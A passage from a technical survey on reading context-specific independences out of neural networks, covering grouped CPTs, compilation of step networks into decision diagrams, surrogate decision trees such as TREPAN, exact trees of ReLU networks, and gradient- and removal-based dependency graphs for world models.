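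The comparison with the tree is less informative, because counting is about the worst case for trees. With 16 parents, an exact tree needs 24,310 leaves at k = 2, 6,188 at k = 4 and 680 at k = 8, while two groups are always enough. The tree did come closer to the other models as the rule got easier to split. The task is easy for a network at every k, because a single logistic unit with equal weights ranks the combinations by their number of 1s, and one threshold then separates the two groups.

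Shen and colleagues take the quick convergence as a sign that the method finds the contexts in the data. They planted the two contexts themselves, so they could have counted how many combinations landed in the right group, but they report only likelihood and the number of contexts. Likelihood is a weak substitute for that count. The best possible loss on these data is 0.199 nats per case (a nat is the natural-log unit of information), and putting one case in a thousand in the wrong group would raise it to only about 0.201. That increase hardly matters for prediction, but a single misplaced combination makes the CSI "if these eight of the 16 parents are 0, the other eight are irrelevant" false.

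The other data set was MNIST, with each image of a handwritten digit reduced to 784 black-or-white pixels. The pixels are the parents, and X is whether the image shows a particular digit (0, 1 or 2 in the results). The grouped CPT was consistently more accurate than a tree with the same number of contexts, but a few groups were sometimes too few to match the network. The grouped CPT's curve also stopped earlier than the tree's. Shen and colleagues explain that a network can become almost 100% confident on most training images, which leaves nothing to cut.

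Grouping by the network's output gives fewer contexts but not a simpler description. A leaf of the tree is defined by a short list of pixel tests, whereas assigning an image to a group uses all 12,577 of the network's parameters. The paper suggests that a CSI in this setting could be a set of pixel values that almost guarantees a digit, but it does not extract any.

### Finding the most probable parents

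One reason to use groups instead of a smooth function is that inference with a smooth function can be hard. Shen and colleagues prove that finding the most probable combination of parent values given X is NP-complete for a logistic CPT, even when the parents are independent of one another. They prove this by reduction from the knapsack problem, where we pick the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

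The connection is fairly direct. Treat each parent as an item, with Uᵢ = 1 meaning that we pack it, and let its prior log-odds of being 1 be the item's value. Say there are three items that weigh 2, 3 and 4, and the limit is 5. Then let

P(X = 1 | u) = σ(M(5.5 − 2u₁ − 3u₂ − 4u₃))

with a large M. This is almost 1 if the packed weight is 5 or less and almost 0 if it is 6 or more. Given X = 1, the most probable parents are the most valuable packing that fits. A fast method for logistic CPTs would therefore solve knapsack problems too.

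Grouping does not remove this difficulty, but it turns the problem into one that existing solvers accept. If the network consists of step units, which output only 0 or 1, a few linear constraints over 0/1 variables describe each unit, and the column of the chosen context adds a constant to the score. The resulting problem is a mixed-integer linear program.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on decoding. A message has n bits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.8. The sender transmits n encoded bits, each the parity of three consecutive message bits, and the channel flips each transmitted bit with probability 5%. The method was not given the code and had to learn it from 16,384 simulated messages, using five-fold cross-validation. Each encoded bit had its own network with eight hidden units and one threshold, which gave two contexts. The solver then searched for the most probable message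 given each received encoding.

| Message bits | Whole messages correct | Single bits correct | Average wrong bits per message | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.750 | 0.902 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.651 | 0.900 | 1.49 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.578 | 0.905 | 1.89 | 1.05 |
| 25 | 0.493 | 0.905 | 2.37 | 11.4 |
| 30 | 0.414 | 0.901 | 2.96 | 140 |

About 90% of individual bits are correct at every length. If the errors were independent, only 4.2% of the 30-bit messages would be entirely correct. The actual figure is 41.4%, so the errors are concentrated in some of the messages. The time grows roughly twelvefold between 25 and 30 bits, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

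The decoding result is the best evidence in the paper that the groups are right, though it is indirect. The planted contexts are parities, which are hard to find by splitting on one variable at a time, and decoding would be unlikely to work this well if the learned groups were very wrong. However, the paper doesn't compare against a decoder that has the true code, so we can't tell how many mistakes come from wrong contexts rather than the channel. At 30 bits, the channel leaves the whole encoding intact only about 21% of the time.

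### From a threshold to a logical formula

The condition "the network's output is above 0.5" defines a context but doesn't describe it in terms of the parents. To get that description, Shen and colleagues use the method from *Compiling Neural Networks into Tractable Boolean Circuits* (Choi, Shi and colleagues, 2019) for translating a network with binary inputs and step units into logic.

A step unit with binary inputs computes a yes-or-no function, whatever its weights are. For example, the earlier unit outputs 1 if 1.15U₁ + 0.95U₂ − 1.05U₃ is at least 0.52. Running it on all eight inputs shows that it outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the statements U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = 0 hold, so this rule gives its output without the weights.

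Testing every input combination is too slow for larger units, so the compiler builds an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD). This is a decision graph that ends in 0 or 1 and tests the inputs in the same order along every path. For the unit above, with the order U₁, U₂, U₃, the running sum after two tests is 0, 0.95, 1.15 or 2.10. Whatever U₃ is, the output is 0 if the sum is 0 and 1 if the sum is 2.10. From both 0.95 and 1.15, the output is 1 if U₃ = 0 and 0 otherwise, so these two branches share one node. The diagram has four test nodes, while a full tree would have seven, and it shows directly that U₃ is irrelevant when U₁ = U₂ = 1.

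This kind of merging can make ordered decision graphs exponentially smaller than trees, as Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2019) point out in *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs*. For example, a decision graph for parity over n inputs needs 2n − 1 nodes.

The compiler then connects the diagrams as the network connects its units, with the output of one becoming an input of the next. The resulting circuit reproduces the step network exactly but is still hard to analyse, since even deciding whether some input makes a general circuit output 1 is NP-complete. A second compilation therefore turns the circuit into a sentential decision diagram (SDD). An OBDD branches on one variable at a time, while an SDD branches on whole formulas about a block of variables and uses a fixed hierarchical division of the variables instead of an order. The compiler works through the circuit gate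 by gate, combining two diagrams at each gate. Each combination takes time proportional to the product of the two diagrams' sizes, but the diagrams can still become very large over a long series of combinations.

The SDD lets us check a context without running the network 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ times. We fix the context's values in the diagram and test whether the other inputs still affect the output, which takes time polynomial in the size of the diagram. For a functional context-specific CPT, Shen and colleagues propose compiling each group into an SDD and attaching its CPT column. They reported no experiments with this method, and the decoding study used the solver instead.

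Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compiled a small convolutional network into such a diagram. The network separates handwritten 0s from 1s in images of 16 × 16 binary pixels with 98.74% accuracy. For one image of a 0, the shortest sufficient reason is three white pixels. If we attach one CPT column to each of the network's two answers, this reason gives a CSI in the narrow sense, which is the form we wanted from extraction. The three pixels are the context, and the other 253 are irrelevant parents.

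It also describes the network and has little to do with handwriting. Shi and colleagues filled in the 253 free pixels so that the image looked like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. Such images lie outside the support. One of the network's filters takes a block of pixels as input, but those pixels are irrelevant in every context because the output does not depend on that filter.

All of this is exact for the step network, which is usually not the network that was trained. Step units have no useful gradient, so Shen et al. and Shi et al. trained with sigmoid units and swapped in step units afterwards. Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023) did the same in *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, and the swap lowered their digit network's accuracy from 99.73% to 99.22%. The average loss is small, but nobody has measured how many contexts the swap changes.

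### The order of the tests

The smallest OBDD for a function is unique once the order of the inputs is fixed, but its size can vary greatly with that order, even for a single unit. For example, a step unit with 20 inputs can compare two ten-digit binary numbers, A and B, and output 1 if A ≥ B. Its weights are 512, 256, …, 1 for the digits of A and −512, −256, …, −1 for the digits of B. If we test the digits in pairs, starting with the most significant, the first pair that differs determines the output, and the diagram has 29 nodes. If we test all of A's digits before any of B's, the diagram must distinguish all 1,024 values of A, and it has 3,059 nodes.

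The size bound of about 2^(n/2) nodes and the NP-hardness result for naive Bayes classifiers also hold for step units. However, if the weights are integers, the running sum can take only a limited number of values. Shi and colleagues use this to bound the diagram at about n × W nodes, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. Real weights can be rounded so that this bound applies. Shi and colleagues trained single units on all 256 pixels to tell 0s from 1s and kept about 97.8% accuracy with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with each further digit, and at five digits all ten runs ran out of memory.

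*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) goes further by using binarised networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1. Each unit's output then depends only on whether at least k of its n inputs have the preferred value, so its diagram needs about k(n − k) nodes, or at most about 2,500 for 100 inputs. Combining the units then becomes the difficult step.

Finding the best input order for an OBDD is NP-hard, and n inputs have n! possible orders. Tang and colleagues avoid this search by using a diagram in which all nodes at the same depth test the same input, but an input may be tested at more than one depth. A boosting procedure picks the input for each depth. On ten networks trained on digits, their circuits had between 1,595 and 4,963 gates, compared with 3,994 to 6,049 for circuits built from ordinary OBDDs, each using the best of 100 random orders. The procedure needs all 2ⁿ input combinations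 of a unit, so it suits units with few connections.

Variable ordering is still a problem for compilers in general. *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026) compares its own ordering with sifting, a standard heuristic that rearranges the variables to shrink the diagram, and finds that sifting gives smaller diagrams but often takes much longer. *The Compilability Thresholds of 2-CNF to OBDD* (2026) restates the known result that almost all Boolean functions need OBDDs of exponential size whatever the variable order, as do some very simple formulas, including some that only join two-variable "or" clauses with "and".

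### The largest networks compiled

According to Shi and colleagues, the 2019 method of Choi and colleagues could handle only dozens of inputs. Later results look contradictory at first.

| Study | Network | Inputs covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 256 pixels, two layers of small filters, one output | all | 5,900 nodes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 36 pixels, hidden layers of 15 and 10, ten classes | all | 153 million nodes in 3 hours |
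| Zhang and colleagues | 64 pixels, one hidden layer of 10, ten classes | all | no result in 8 hours |
| Zhang and colleagues | 784 pixels, four hidden layers of 50, ten classes | images within 6 pixels of a given one | about 16 million nodes in 3 hours |

A 256-pixel network can be easier to compile than a 64-pixel one, most likely because its units have fewer connections. In the network that Shi and colleagues compiled, no unit reads more than nine values, while every hidden unit in the binarised networks reads the whole previous layer. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the number of hidden units per layer mainly determines how hard compilation is. The two studies also differ in the type of diagram and the number of classes, so this is not a clean comparison.

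The 784-pixel result covers only images that differ from a given image in at most six pixels. Each such neighbourhood contains about 3 × 10¹⁴ of the roughly 10²³⁶ possible images, and a context that holds there may fail elsewhere. Even with this restriction, compilation ran out of time for one of the ten starting images. The largest binarised network that compiled over all inputs took 36 pixels and classified only 27% of test digits correctly, which is too inaccurate to be worth explaining.

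The size of the compiled SDD is also hard to predict from the architecture. Shi and colleagues trained the same architecture twice to tell 1s from 2s, changing only the random seed. The accuracies were 98.18% and 96.93%, and the SDDs had 1,298 and 203 nodes. Averaged over all possible images, flipping the first network's answer took 11.77 pixel changes, and flipping the second's took 3.62. The compiled functions are therefore quite different despite the networks' similar accuracy.

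More recent work mostly concerns the representation and its uses. Bertossi and León, in *Compiling Neural Network Classifiers into Boolean Circuits for Efficient Shap-Score Computation*, use compiled circuits to calculate how much each input contributes to a decision, much faster than by querying the network. Onaka, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Decomposition Meets Knowledge Compilation*, show that tensor trains, which store a function as a chain of small matrices, are more compact than OBDDs and support the same operations in polynomial time. However, tensor trains have no paths from which to read contexts. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) studies approximations inside the gate-by-gate compilation, which would give up exactness for speed.

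*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) presents a method that learns a Boolean circuit from data and then compiles it into a neural network that reproduces the circuit without error on binary inputs. The circuit is known before the network is built, so it does not need to be extracted, but the method does not help with networks already trained in the usual way.

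## Decision trees fitted to a network's answers

Compilation accounts for every possible input, which restricts it to small or sparsely connected networks. If we drop that requirement, we can run the network, called the teacher, on a sample of inputs and fit a decision tree, called a surrogate tree, to its outputs. This works for a network of any size because the method needs only the outputs. The surrogate tree has the same kind of structure as the trees that Friedman and Goldszmidt learned from data, so its leaves look like contexts, though they may not be.

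### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced an algorithm called TREPAN. Li, Song and colleagues (2022), who survey combinations of networks and trees, count it as the first tree-based method of this kind. An ordinary tree learner runs out of data on the way down, because every split divides the training cases among the branches. TREPAN can always ask the network to label more inputs:

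1. Run the network on the training cases and replace their labels with the network's.
2. Start with a tree that is a single leaf.
3. Pick the leaf n with the largest value of reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)). Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree and the network give the same class.
4. Gather at least 1,000 inputs that arrive at that leaf. If there are too few training cases, generate the rest by drawing each feature at random from its own distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path from the root. The network labels them.
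5. Find the single-feature test that best separates the classes, then try to extend it to an m-of-n test, and split the leaf.
6. Leave a new child as a leaf for good if, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of its inputs have the same class. Otherwise it can be split later. Stop when no such leaf remains or the tree has 15 internal nodes.

The product in step 3 is the share of all inputs that reach the leaf and on which the tree disagrees with the network. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs with a fidelity of 0.9 scores 0.04, so TREPAN splits it before a leaf that receives 5% with a fidelity of 0.5, which scores 0.025.

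An m-of-n test holds if at least m of its n conditions hold. The three-input step unit from the previous section computes a 2-of-3 test. These tests suit networks because units add up evidence. Shen and colleagues' counting rule with 16 parents and k = 2, the worst case for ordinary trees, needs only one 9-of-16 test. TREPAN builds the test greedily, starting from the best single condition and adding one condition at a time. Each addition either keeps m the same or raises it by one, so reaching a 9-of-16 test takes 15 additions.

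A leaf below an m-of-n test is a context in the broad sense. With fixed values, "nine of 16" would take 11,440 overlapping contexts.

TREPAN draws each feature of a generated input independently, so it ignores dependencies between features. If V and W always have the same value in the data and each is true half the time, half of the generated inputs will have a combination of V and W that never occurs. On the heart disease data described below, a training set has at most 273 patients, so at least 727 of the 1,000 inputs used to choose the first split are generated. The splits therefore depend partly on how the network behaves outside the support of the data distribution.

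### Fidelity and accuracy

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets: heart disease (13 features, 303 cases), promoters (DNA sequences where the reading of a gene begins; 57 features, 468 cases), protein-coding regions in DNA (64 features, 20,000 cases) and votes in the US Congress (15 features, 435 cases). The networks had at most one hidden layer of 40 units, a normal size in 1996. C4.5, a standard tree learner, learned from the data alone. Accuracy is the percentage of test cases classified correctly, and fidelity is the percentage on which the tree and the network agree.

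| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 internal nodes | TREPAN internal nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, although the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. They also had fewer internal nodes, but each node can hold a long m-of-n test. When every condition is counted, TREPAN's tree for the promoter data has 23.8 symbols and C4.5's has 11.2.

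On the promoter data, the tree is a decent classifier but a poor guide to the network's mistakes. It matches the true labels more often than it matches the network. There are two classes, so when the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagree on 14.3% of cases, and the network is 3.0 points more accurate, so the network alone is right on about 8.65% of cases and the tree alone on about 5.65%. The network is wrong on 9.4% of cases, and the tree repeats only 40% of these mistakes. By the same calculation, the tree for the voting data repeats 83% of its network's mistakes.

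According to Li and colleagues, later researchers mostly either replaced TREPAN's m-of-n tests with ordinary ones, which are easier to apply to data with many features, or extended TREPAN beyond classification. They also changed how they produce the extra inputs. One method searches for them with a genetic algorithm and then filters out outliers.

### Fresh samples at every node

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also use the network to label as many inputs as needed, but they model the inputs more carefully. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs, in which features are independent within each component but can be dependent across the whole mixture. The tree uses only tests of the form "feature i is at most t". For each leaf, the algorithm draws n new inputs that satisfy the tests on its path, labels them with the network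 and finds the split that most reduces the mix of classes. It then splits the leaf with the largest reduction, weighted by how often inputs reach that leaf.

The tests on a path confine each feature to an interval, and together these intervals form a box from which the algorithm can sample directly. It reweights the mixture's components by how much of their probability lies in the box, picks one, and draws each feature from a Gaussian cut off at the interval's ends. Breiman and Shang's older "born-again" tree method instead draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that fall outside the box. If every split divides the inputs evenly, one draw in 1,024 reaches a given node at depth ten, so 1,000 usable samples would take about a million draws.

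Bastani and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the extracted tree converges to the one that the greedy procedure would build with infinite data. However, that tree may still approximate the teacher poorly. For example, suppose the teacher computes a parity, such as whether two independent inputs, each symmetric around zero, have different signs. No first split helps predict the output, so the greedy procedure stops at the root, and its tree agrees with the teacher half of the time, even with infinite data.

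The main tests used a random forest that predicts diabetes risk and a controller that balances a pole on a cart. On five smaller data sets, the trees were fitted to neural networks. The table compares these trees with those from CART, another standard tree learner. The first three rows give the F₁ score with the network's labels as the truth (1 is perfect agreement). The last two give the mean squared difference from the network's predictions, so lower is better.

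| Data set | Cases | Bastani and colleagues | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 366 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Car fuel consumption | 398 | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | 382 | 4.27 | 5.10 |

The extracted trees are better in every row, though often not by much. On the student grades, the network's squared error against the real grades is 6.60, and the tree's error against the network is nearly as large, so I would not trust contexts read from that tree. The trees also vary between runs, even with thousands of samples per node.

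### Soft trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, train the tree by gradient descent, like a network. Each internal node i has a weight for every input and sends the case to the right with probability

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x · wᵢ + bᵢ)),

where β controls how sharp the decision is. Each leaf holds a fixed probability distribution over the classes. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of reaching its leaf. Training minimises the cross-entropy between each leaf's distribution and the target, weighted by that chance. An extra penalty pushes each node to send half of the cases each way, because without it some nodes sent nearly everything to one side and stopped learning. The penalty halves with each level, since an even split makes less sense near the leaves.

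The targets mix the true labels with the network's predictions. On MNIST, a tree of depth 8 reached a test accuracy of 94.45% when trained on the labels alone and 96.76% with the mixed targets, while the network reached 99.21%. On Connect4 positions, distillation raised the accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60%. On a data set of letters described by numerical attributes, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.0% at depth 9, while the teacher, an ensemble of networks, reached 95.9%.

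Frosst and Hinton do not report fidelity, but the accuracies of the tree and its teacher put bounds on it. The two models must agree wherever both are right and disagree wherever only one is. Fidelity must therefore be between 95.97% and 97.55% on MNIST and between 76.9% and 85.1% on the letters, so the tree gives a different answer from its teacher on at least one letter in seven.

Each leaf of a soft tree holds a distribution, as a CPT column requires, instead of a label. Frosst and Hinton predict with the most probable leaf, so each image gets exactly one CPT column, and a tree of depth 8 has at most 256 columns. But on MNIST each of the tree's 255 tests has a weight for every one of the 784 pixels, so a single path involves 6,272 weights. Because every path uses every pixel, no path gives a context in the narrow sense.

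The path to the chosen leaf does not fully explain why the tree chose it. Suppose the root sends a case right with probability 0.6, the right child splits it evenly between two leaves, and the left child sends it to one leaf with probability 0.9. Each leaf on the right gets probability 0.30, but that leaf on the left gets 0.36 and is chosen, although the case was more likely to go right at the root.

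### When a surrogate tree is a tree CPT

For a surrogate tree to be a tree CPT of the network, its leaves must hold probabilities, and the network's output must be nearly constant within each leaf. The leaves of TREPAN's trees and of Bastani and colleagues' classification trees hold labels instead of probabilities. Replacing each label with the network's average output in that leaf easily fixes this. The second condition is harder to meet, and label fidelity does not measure it.

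Take a network with three binary parents. U and W are each true half of the time, V is true 80% of the time, and all three are independent. The network's outputs are:

| U | V | W | Share of inputs | Network's P(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 20% | 0.95 |
| true | true | false | 20% | 0.90 |
| true | false | true | 5% | 0.60 |
| true | false | false | 5% | 0.40 |
| false | true | true | 20% | 0.45 |
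| false | true | false | 20% | 0.45 |
| false | false | true | 5% | 0.05 |
| false | false | false | 5% | 0.05 |

A tree with the single test "is U true?" and the labels 1 and 0 agrees with the network's labels on 95% of inputs, all except those in the fourth row. If we read this tree as a tree CPT, it implies that V and W are irrelevant once we know U, which is false in both contexts. When U is true, the network's probability ranges from 0.40 to 0.95, and when U is false, V changes it from 0.05 to 0.45.

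TREPAN would raise this tree's fidelity to 100% but leave the false independence between X and V in place. When U is true, only 90% of inputs have the label 1, so TREPAN would split that leaf with the test "at least one of V and W is true". When U is false, every input has the label 0, so TREPAN would not split that leaf, however many inputs we sampled.

We can see the difference by giving each leaf the network's average output and measuring how far the individual outputs are from it:

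| Tree | Leaves | Label fidelity | Average deviation | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U only | 2 | 95% | 0.132 | 0.44 |
| U, then "V or W" if U is true | 3 | 100% | 0.093 | 0.32 |
| U, then V, then W if U is true and V is false | 5 | 100% | 0.010 | 0.025 |

The five-leaf tree gives a correct CSI, that W is irrelevant when U is false. It also gives an approximate one, that W hardly matters when U and V are both true. To find it, the learner has to fit the network's probabilities instead of its labels. For a binary X, the regression version of Bastani and colleagues' algorithm could do this by predicting the network's probability.

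A tree fitted to a network's labels can stop splitting once it agrees with the network on every input. A tree fitted to a smooth network's probabilities will usually grow into the full table if it keeps splitting until the outputs in each leaf are equal, so the user has to set a tolerance, with the side effects described earlier. The deviations should also be measured on new inputs, because the splits were chosen to make them small on the inputs used for fitting.

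### The exact tree of a piecewise-linear network

For many networks, an exactly equivalent tree exists, so no fitting is needed. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) gives a construction for networks with piecewise linear activation functions, most commonly the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If we know which hidden units are active, meaning their input is positive, the network is a linear function of its inputs, apart from the final sigmoid or softmax. The tree therefore tests whether each unit is active, one unit at a time. Tests for the first layer use the network's own weights. For later layers, the construction multiplies the weight matrices together, with the rows of inactive units set to zero, which gives each unit's input as a linear function of the original inputs. Each leaf holds the linear function for its pattern of active units.

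The table for U, V and W from the first section shows what such a tree looks like. With true coded as 1 and false as 0, a network with one ReLU unit and a direct connection from U reproduces the table exactly, up to rounding:

log-odds of X = −0.41 + 2.60U + 1.25 · max(0, W − V − U)

The equivalent tree has one test and two leaves:

- If W − V − U > 0, the log-odds are −0.41 + 1.35U − 1.25V + 1.25W.
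- Otherwise, they are −0.41 + 2.60U.

This tree is smaller than the four-leaf tree CPT, but it shows no CSI. Seven of the eight input combinations reach the second leaf, where the probability is 0.9 or 0.4 depending on U. To find that V and W are irrelevant when U is true, we have to notice that W − V − 1 is never positive for binary inputs. This network is also hand-made, with convenient weights. Training would leave small weights on V and W in the second leaf, so both would matter a little everywhere.

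In general, each leaf of the exact tree is a logistic CPT that applies to one region of the input space. Every input with a nonzero weight in that region matters throughout it, and trained weights are almost never exactly zero. In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee build networks on the gradients of ReLU networks. These gradients are constant within each region, so the leaves hold constants instead of linear functions. M neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. The tests still combine several inputs, so even constant leaves give only contexts in the broad sense.

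Aytekin's smallest example is easy to read because it has a single input. He trained a network with two hidden layers of two units to compute y = x² from 5,000 points between −2.5 and 2.5. The full tree has 16 leaves, but many can never be reached. For instance, no x below −1.16 can fail the test x < 0.32. Removing the unreachable branches leaves five intervals, with boundaries at −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1, and a straight line on each. The boundaries are not symmetric about zero, so the network did not learn the symmetry of x².

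The tree for a network with d hidden ReLU units has up to 2ᵈ leaves, so a layer of 64 units can produce 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. With two inputs, most of these leaves are unreachable, because 64 lines divide a plane into at most 2,081 pieces. With 64 or more inputs, all of them can be reachable. If the hidden layers use an activation function without straight pieces, such as the sigmoid, the tree would need infinitely many branches.

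*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT, an algorithm that avoids an explosion in the number of branches by building only those that training cases use. It also handles convolutional and recurrent networks. On three small classification data sets, RENTT's running time grew with the number of hidden units raised to a power between 1.3 and 1.5, while the time of an exact algorithm from 2020 grew with roughly the 19th power. By extrapolation, RENTT would take between 3 and 30 minutes for 10,000 hidden units but would need between 31 and 630 GB of memory.

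The tree's outputs match the network's to machine precision, but only for patterns of active units that occur in the training data. For a new pattern, the algorithm has to add another branch. Each leaf needs at least one training case, so a tree built from Iris, a data set of 150 flowers, has at most 150 leaves however large the network is. If the network is large enough, nearly every case may have its own leaf, making the tree close to a list of the training cases with a linear function attached to each. Monke and colleagues accept that their trees may be too complex to understand, and calculate each input's importance from the weights in the leaves.

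Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, also start from individual inputs. They run the network on one input and work backwards from the output, keeping only the units and connections that contribute enough to the result. This gives a decision path for that input, and merging the paths of many inputs gives a tree. Despite the title, the tree is not exactly equivalent to the network, because dropping small contributions can change whether a unit is on. If three connections contribute 3.0, −2.9 and −0.2 to a ReLU unit, the sum is −0.1 and the unit is off. Without the −0.2, the sum is 0.1 and the unit is on. Seidel and Borghoff built a working prototype but report no tree sizes or fidelity, so we can't tell how often this happens.

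*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that uses the network's internals to find an ordinary decision tree. The algorithm is faster than the best known methods for learning trees from data or queries. It relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which here means that the hidden activations linearly encode whether an input follows each path from the root of the tree. The algorithm could help with a network that has in effect learned a tree CPT, but the hypothesis is a strong assumption about a network trained in the usual way.

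The exact tree can confirm a context-specific independence if the inputs are continuous and vary over intervals. The network's output does not depend on a variable V in a context exactly when V has zero weight in every region that inputs in that context can fall in, because the log-odds change continuously from one region to the next. Confirming this requires visiting all of those regions, and there may be too many to check. For a single input, we do not need the tree, because the weights in that input's leaf are the gradient of the log-odds at that input.

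## Dependencies read from gradients, attention and learned masks

We can pick one input and ask which variables affect the output there, without visiting every region of an exact tree. Researchers developed most methods of this kind for world models, networks that predict the next state of an environment from its current state and an agent's action. Here the parents are the action and the objects' current positions and velocities, and each variable of the next state is a child.

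### One graph per state

Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, use billiards to explain why a single graph is not enough. Any ball can hit any other during a game, so a graph that holds in every state links every pair of balls. At most moments, few balls are close enough to touch, so a graph for one such moment would have few edges.

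Pitis and colleagues define a graph for a region of states and actions. Variable i has an edge to the next value of variable j if the region contains two state-action pairs that differ only in i and lead to different next values of j. A missing edge is a contextual independence in the broad sense, with the region as the context. Shrinking the region can remove edges but never adds any. A per-input dependency graph, which this literature calls a local causal graph, is the graph for a small neighbourhood of one such pair. Pitis and colleagues relate it to context-specific independence (CSI) and apply it to continuous positions and velocities.

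Two states can have the same graph without belonging to the same context. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one with an icy floor. Within either room the floor never changes, so it has no edge to an object's movement. In a region that contains both rooms, the floor varies and has that edge. Before merging states into one context, we therefore have to check that their graphs match and that the same rule produces their outcomes.

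### The Jacobian and its threshold

For a network h, the Jacobian at an input x is the matrix of derivatives Jⱼᵢ(x) = ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ. Each entry is the rate at which output j changes with input i at x. If the real dynamics are differentiable, Pitis and colleagues take the nonzero entries of the dynamics' Jacobian at a state as the true graph for that state. The entries of a trained network's Jacobian are almost never exactly zero, so its graph has an edge from i to j only where |Jⱼᵢ(x)| exceeds a threshold τ.

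An output can depend on an input even where the gradient between them is zero. Suppose the output is ReLU(y − 0.9) and y is 0.5. The gradient is zero and small changes to y leave the output at 0, but setting y to 1 raises it to 0.1. *Dynamic Sparsity* (Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2025) states the general rule that a missing edge implies a zero derivative, but a zero derivative at one point does not prove that the edge is missing. To prove that, the derivative must be zero everywhere.

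Whether the gradient is misleading here depends on the claim we want to make. Changing y has no effect within the region where y is below 0.9, so that region is a context in the broad sense. The independence fails in the narrow sense because it does not hold for every value of y, and we have to know y to tell whether we are in the region.

The threshold causes false independences too, especially when the output is a probability. In the admissions classifier, which has no CSIs, removing good grades from a student with all four positive features lowers the predicted probability from 0.9971 to 0.5642. If we treat the classifier as a logistic function of four inputs coded as 0 or 1, the gradient for good grades for that student is only about 0.016, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. The other three gradients are smaller still. With a threshold of 0.02, all four features would appear irrelevant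 in the Jacobian.

The units also change the graph. If an output changes by 2 per metre of an object's position, it changes by 0.02 per centimetre, so a threshold of 0.05 keeps the edge in metres and deletes it in centimetres. Normalising the inputs helps, but the graph then depends on the data used to normalise them.

### Leaving an input out

A larger change than the one behind a gradient is to remove the input. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, train one network for each variable of the next state. The network turns every current variable into a vector of features and takes the largest value in each position across these vectors. Setting a variable's vector to −∞ removes the variable, because it can then never supply the largest value. During training, the network practises predicting both with all inputs and with a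 randomly chosen input removed. It can then estimate the conditional mutual information between input i and the next value of j:

average of log [ p(next j | all inputs) / p(next j | all inputs except i) ]

An edge exists if this average reaches a threshold. The test finds the dependence on y in the ReLU example as long as the data contain enough values above 0.9. But it averages over all states, so it gives one graph for the whole environment and can miss an input that matters only in rare states.

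Removal also fails for inputs that always move together. The network can predict just as well without either one, so neither gets an edge. Wang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the state contains no redundant information, such as a robot arm's joint angles together with its hand position.

The experiments show how much a dense network, one that uses every input for every output, can rely on irrelevant inputs. In some of the more complex settings, the accuracy of dense models fell by 60 to 90% on states unlike those in training, while the model restricted to the inputs that passed the test kept about the same accuracy.

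### A bound from the weights alone

Changing one unit by a small amount changes a unit in the next layer by at most the absolute value of the weight between them, provided that the activation function's slope never exceeds 1. This holds for the ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh. Multiplying these limits along each path through the network, and adding up the paths, gives

|J(x)| ≤ |W₍L₎| · … · |W₍₂₎| · |W₍₁₎| for every input x,

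where |W₍l₎| is the weight matrix of layer l with every entry replaced by its absolute value. If an entry of the product is zero, no chain of nonzero weights connects that input to that output, so the input cannot affect the output in any state. The missing connections in Bengio and Bengio's network work this way.

An entry above zero does not prove a dependency. For the two hidden units that copy V and cancel, the derivative is 1 − 1 = 0, but the bound is 1 + 1 = 2. The bound is also the same in every state, so it cannot identify the context in which a dependency holds. For ReLU(y − 0.9), it is 1 whether the unit is on or off.

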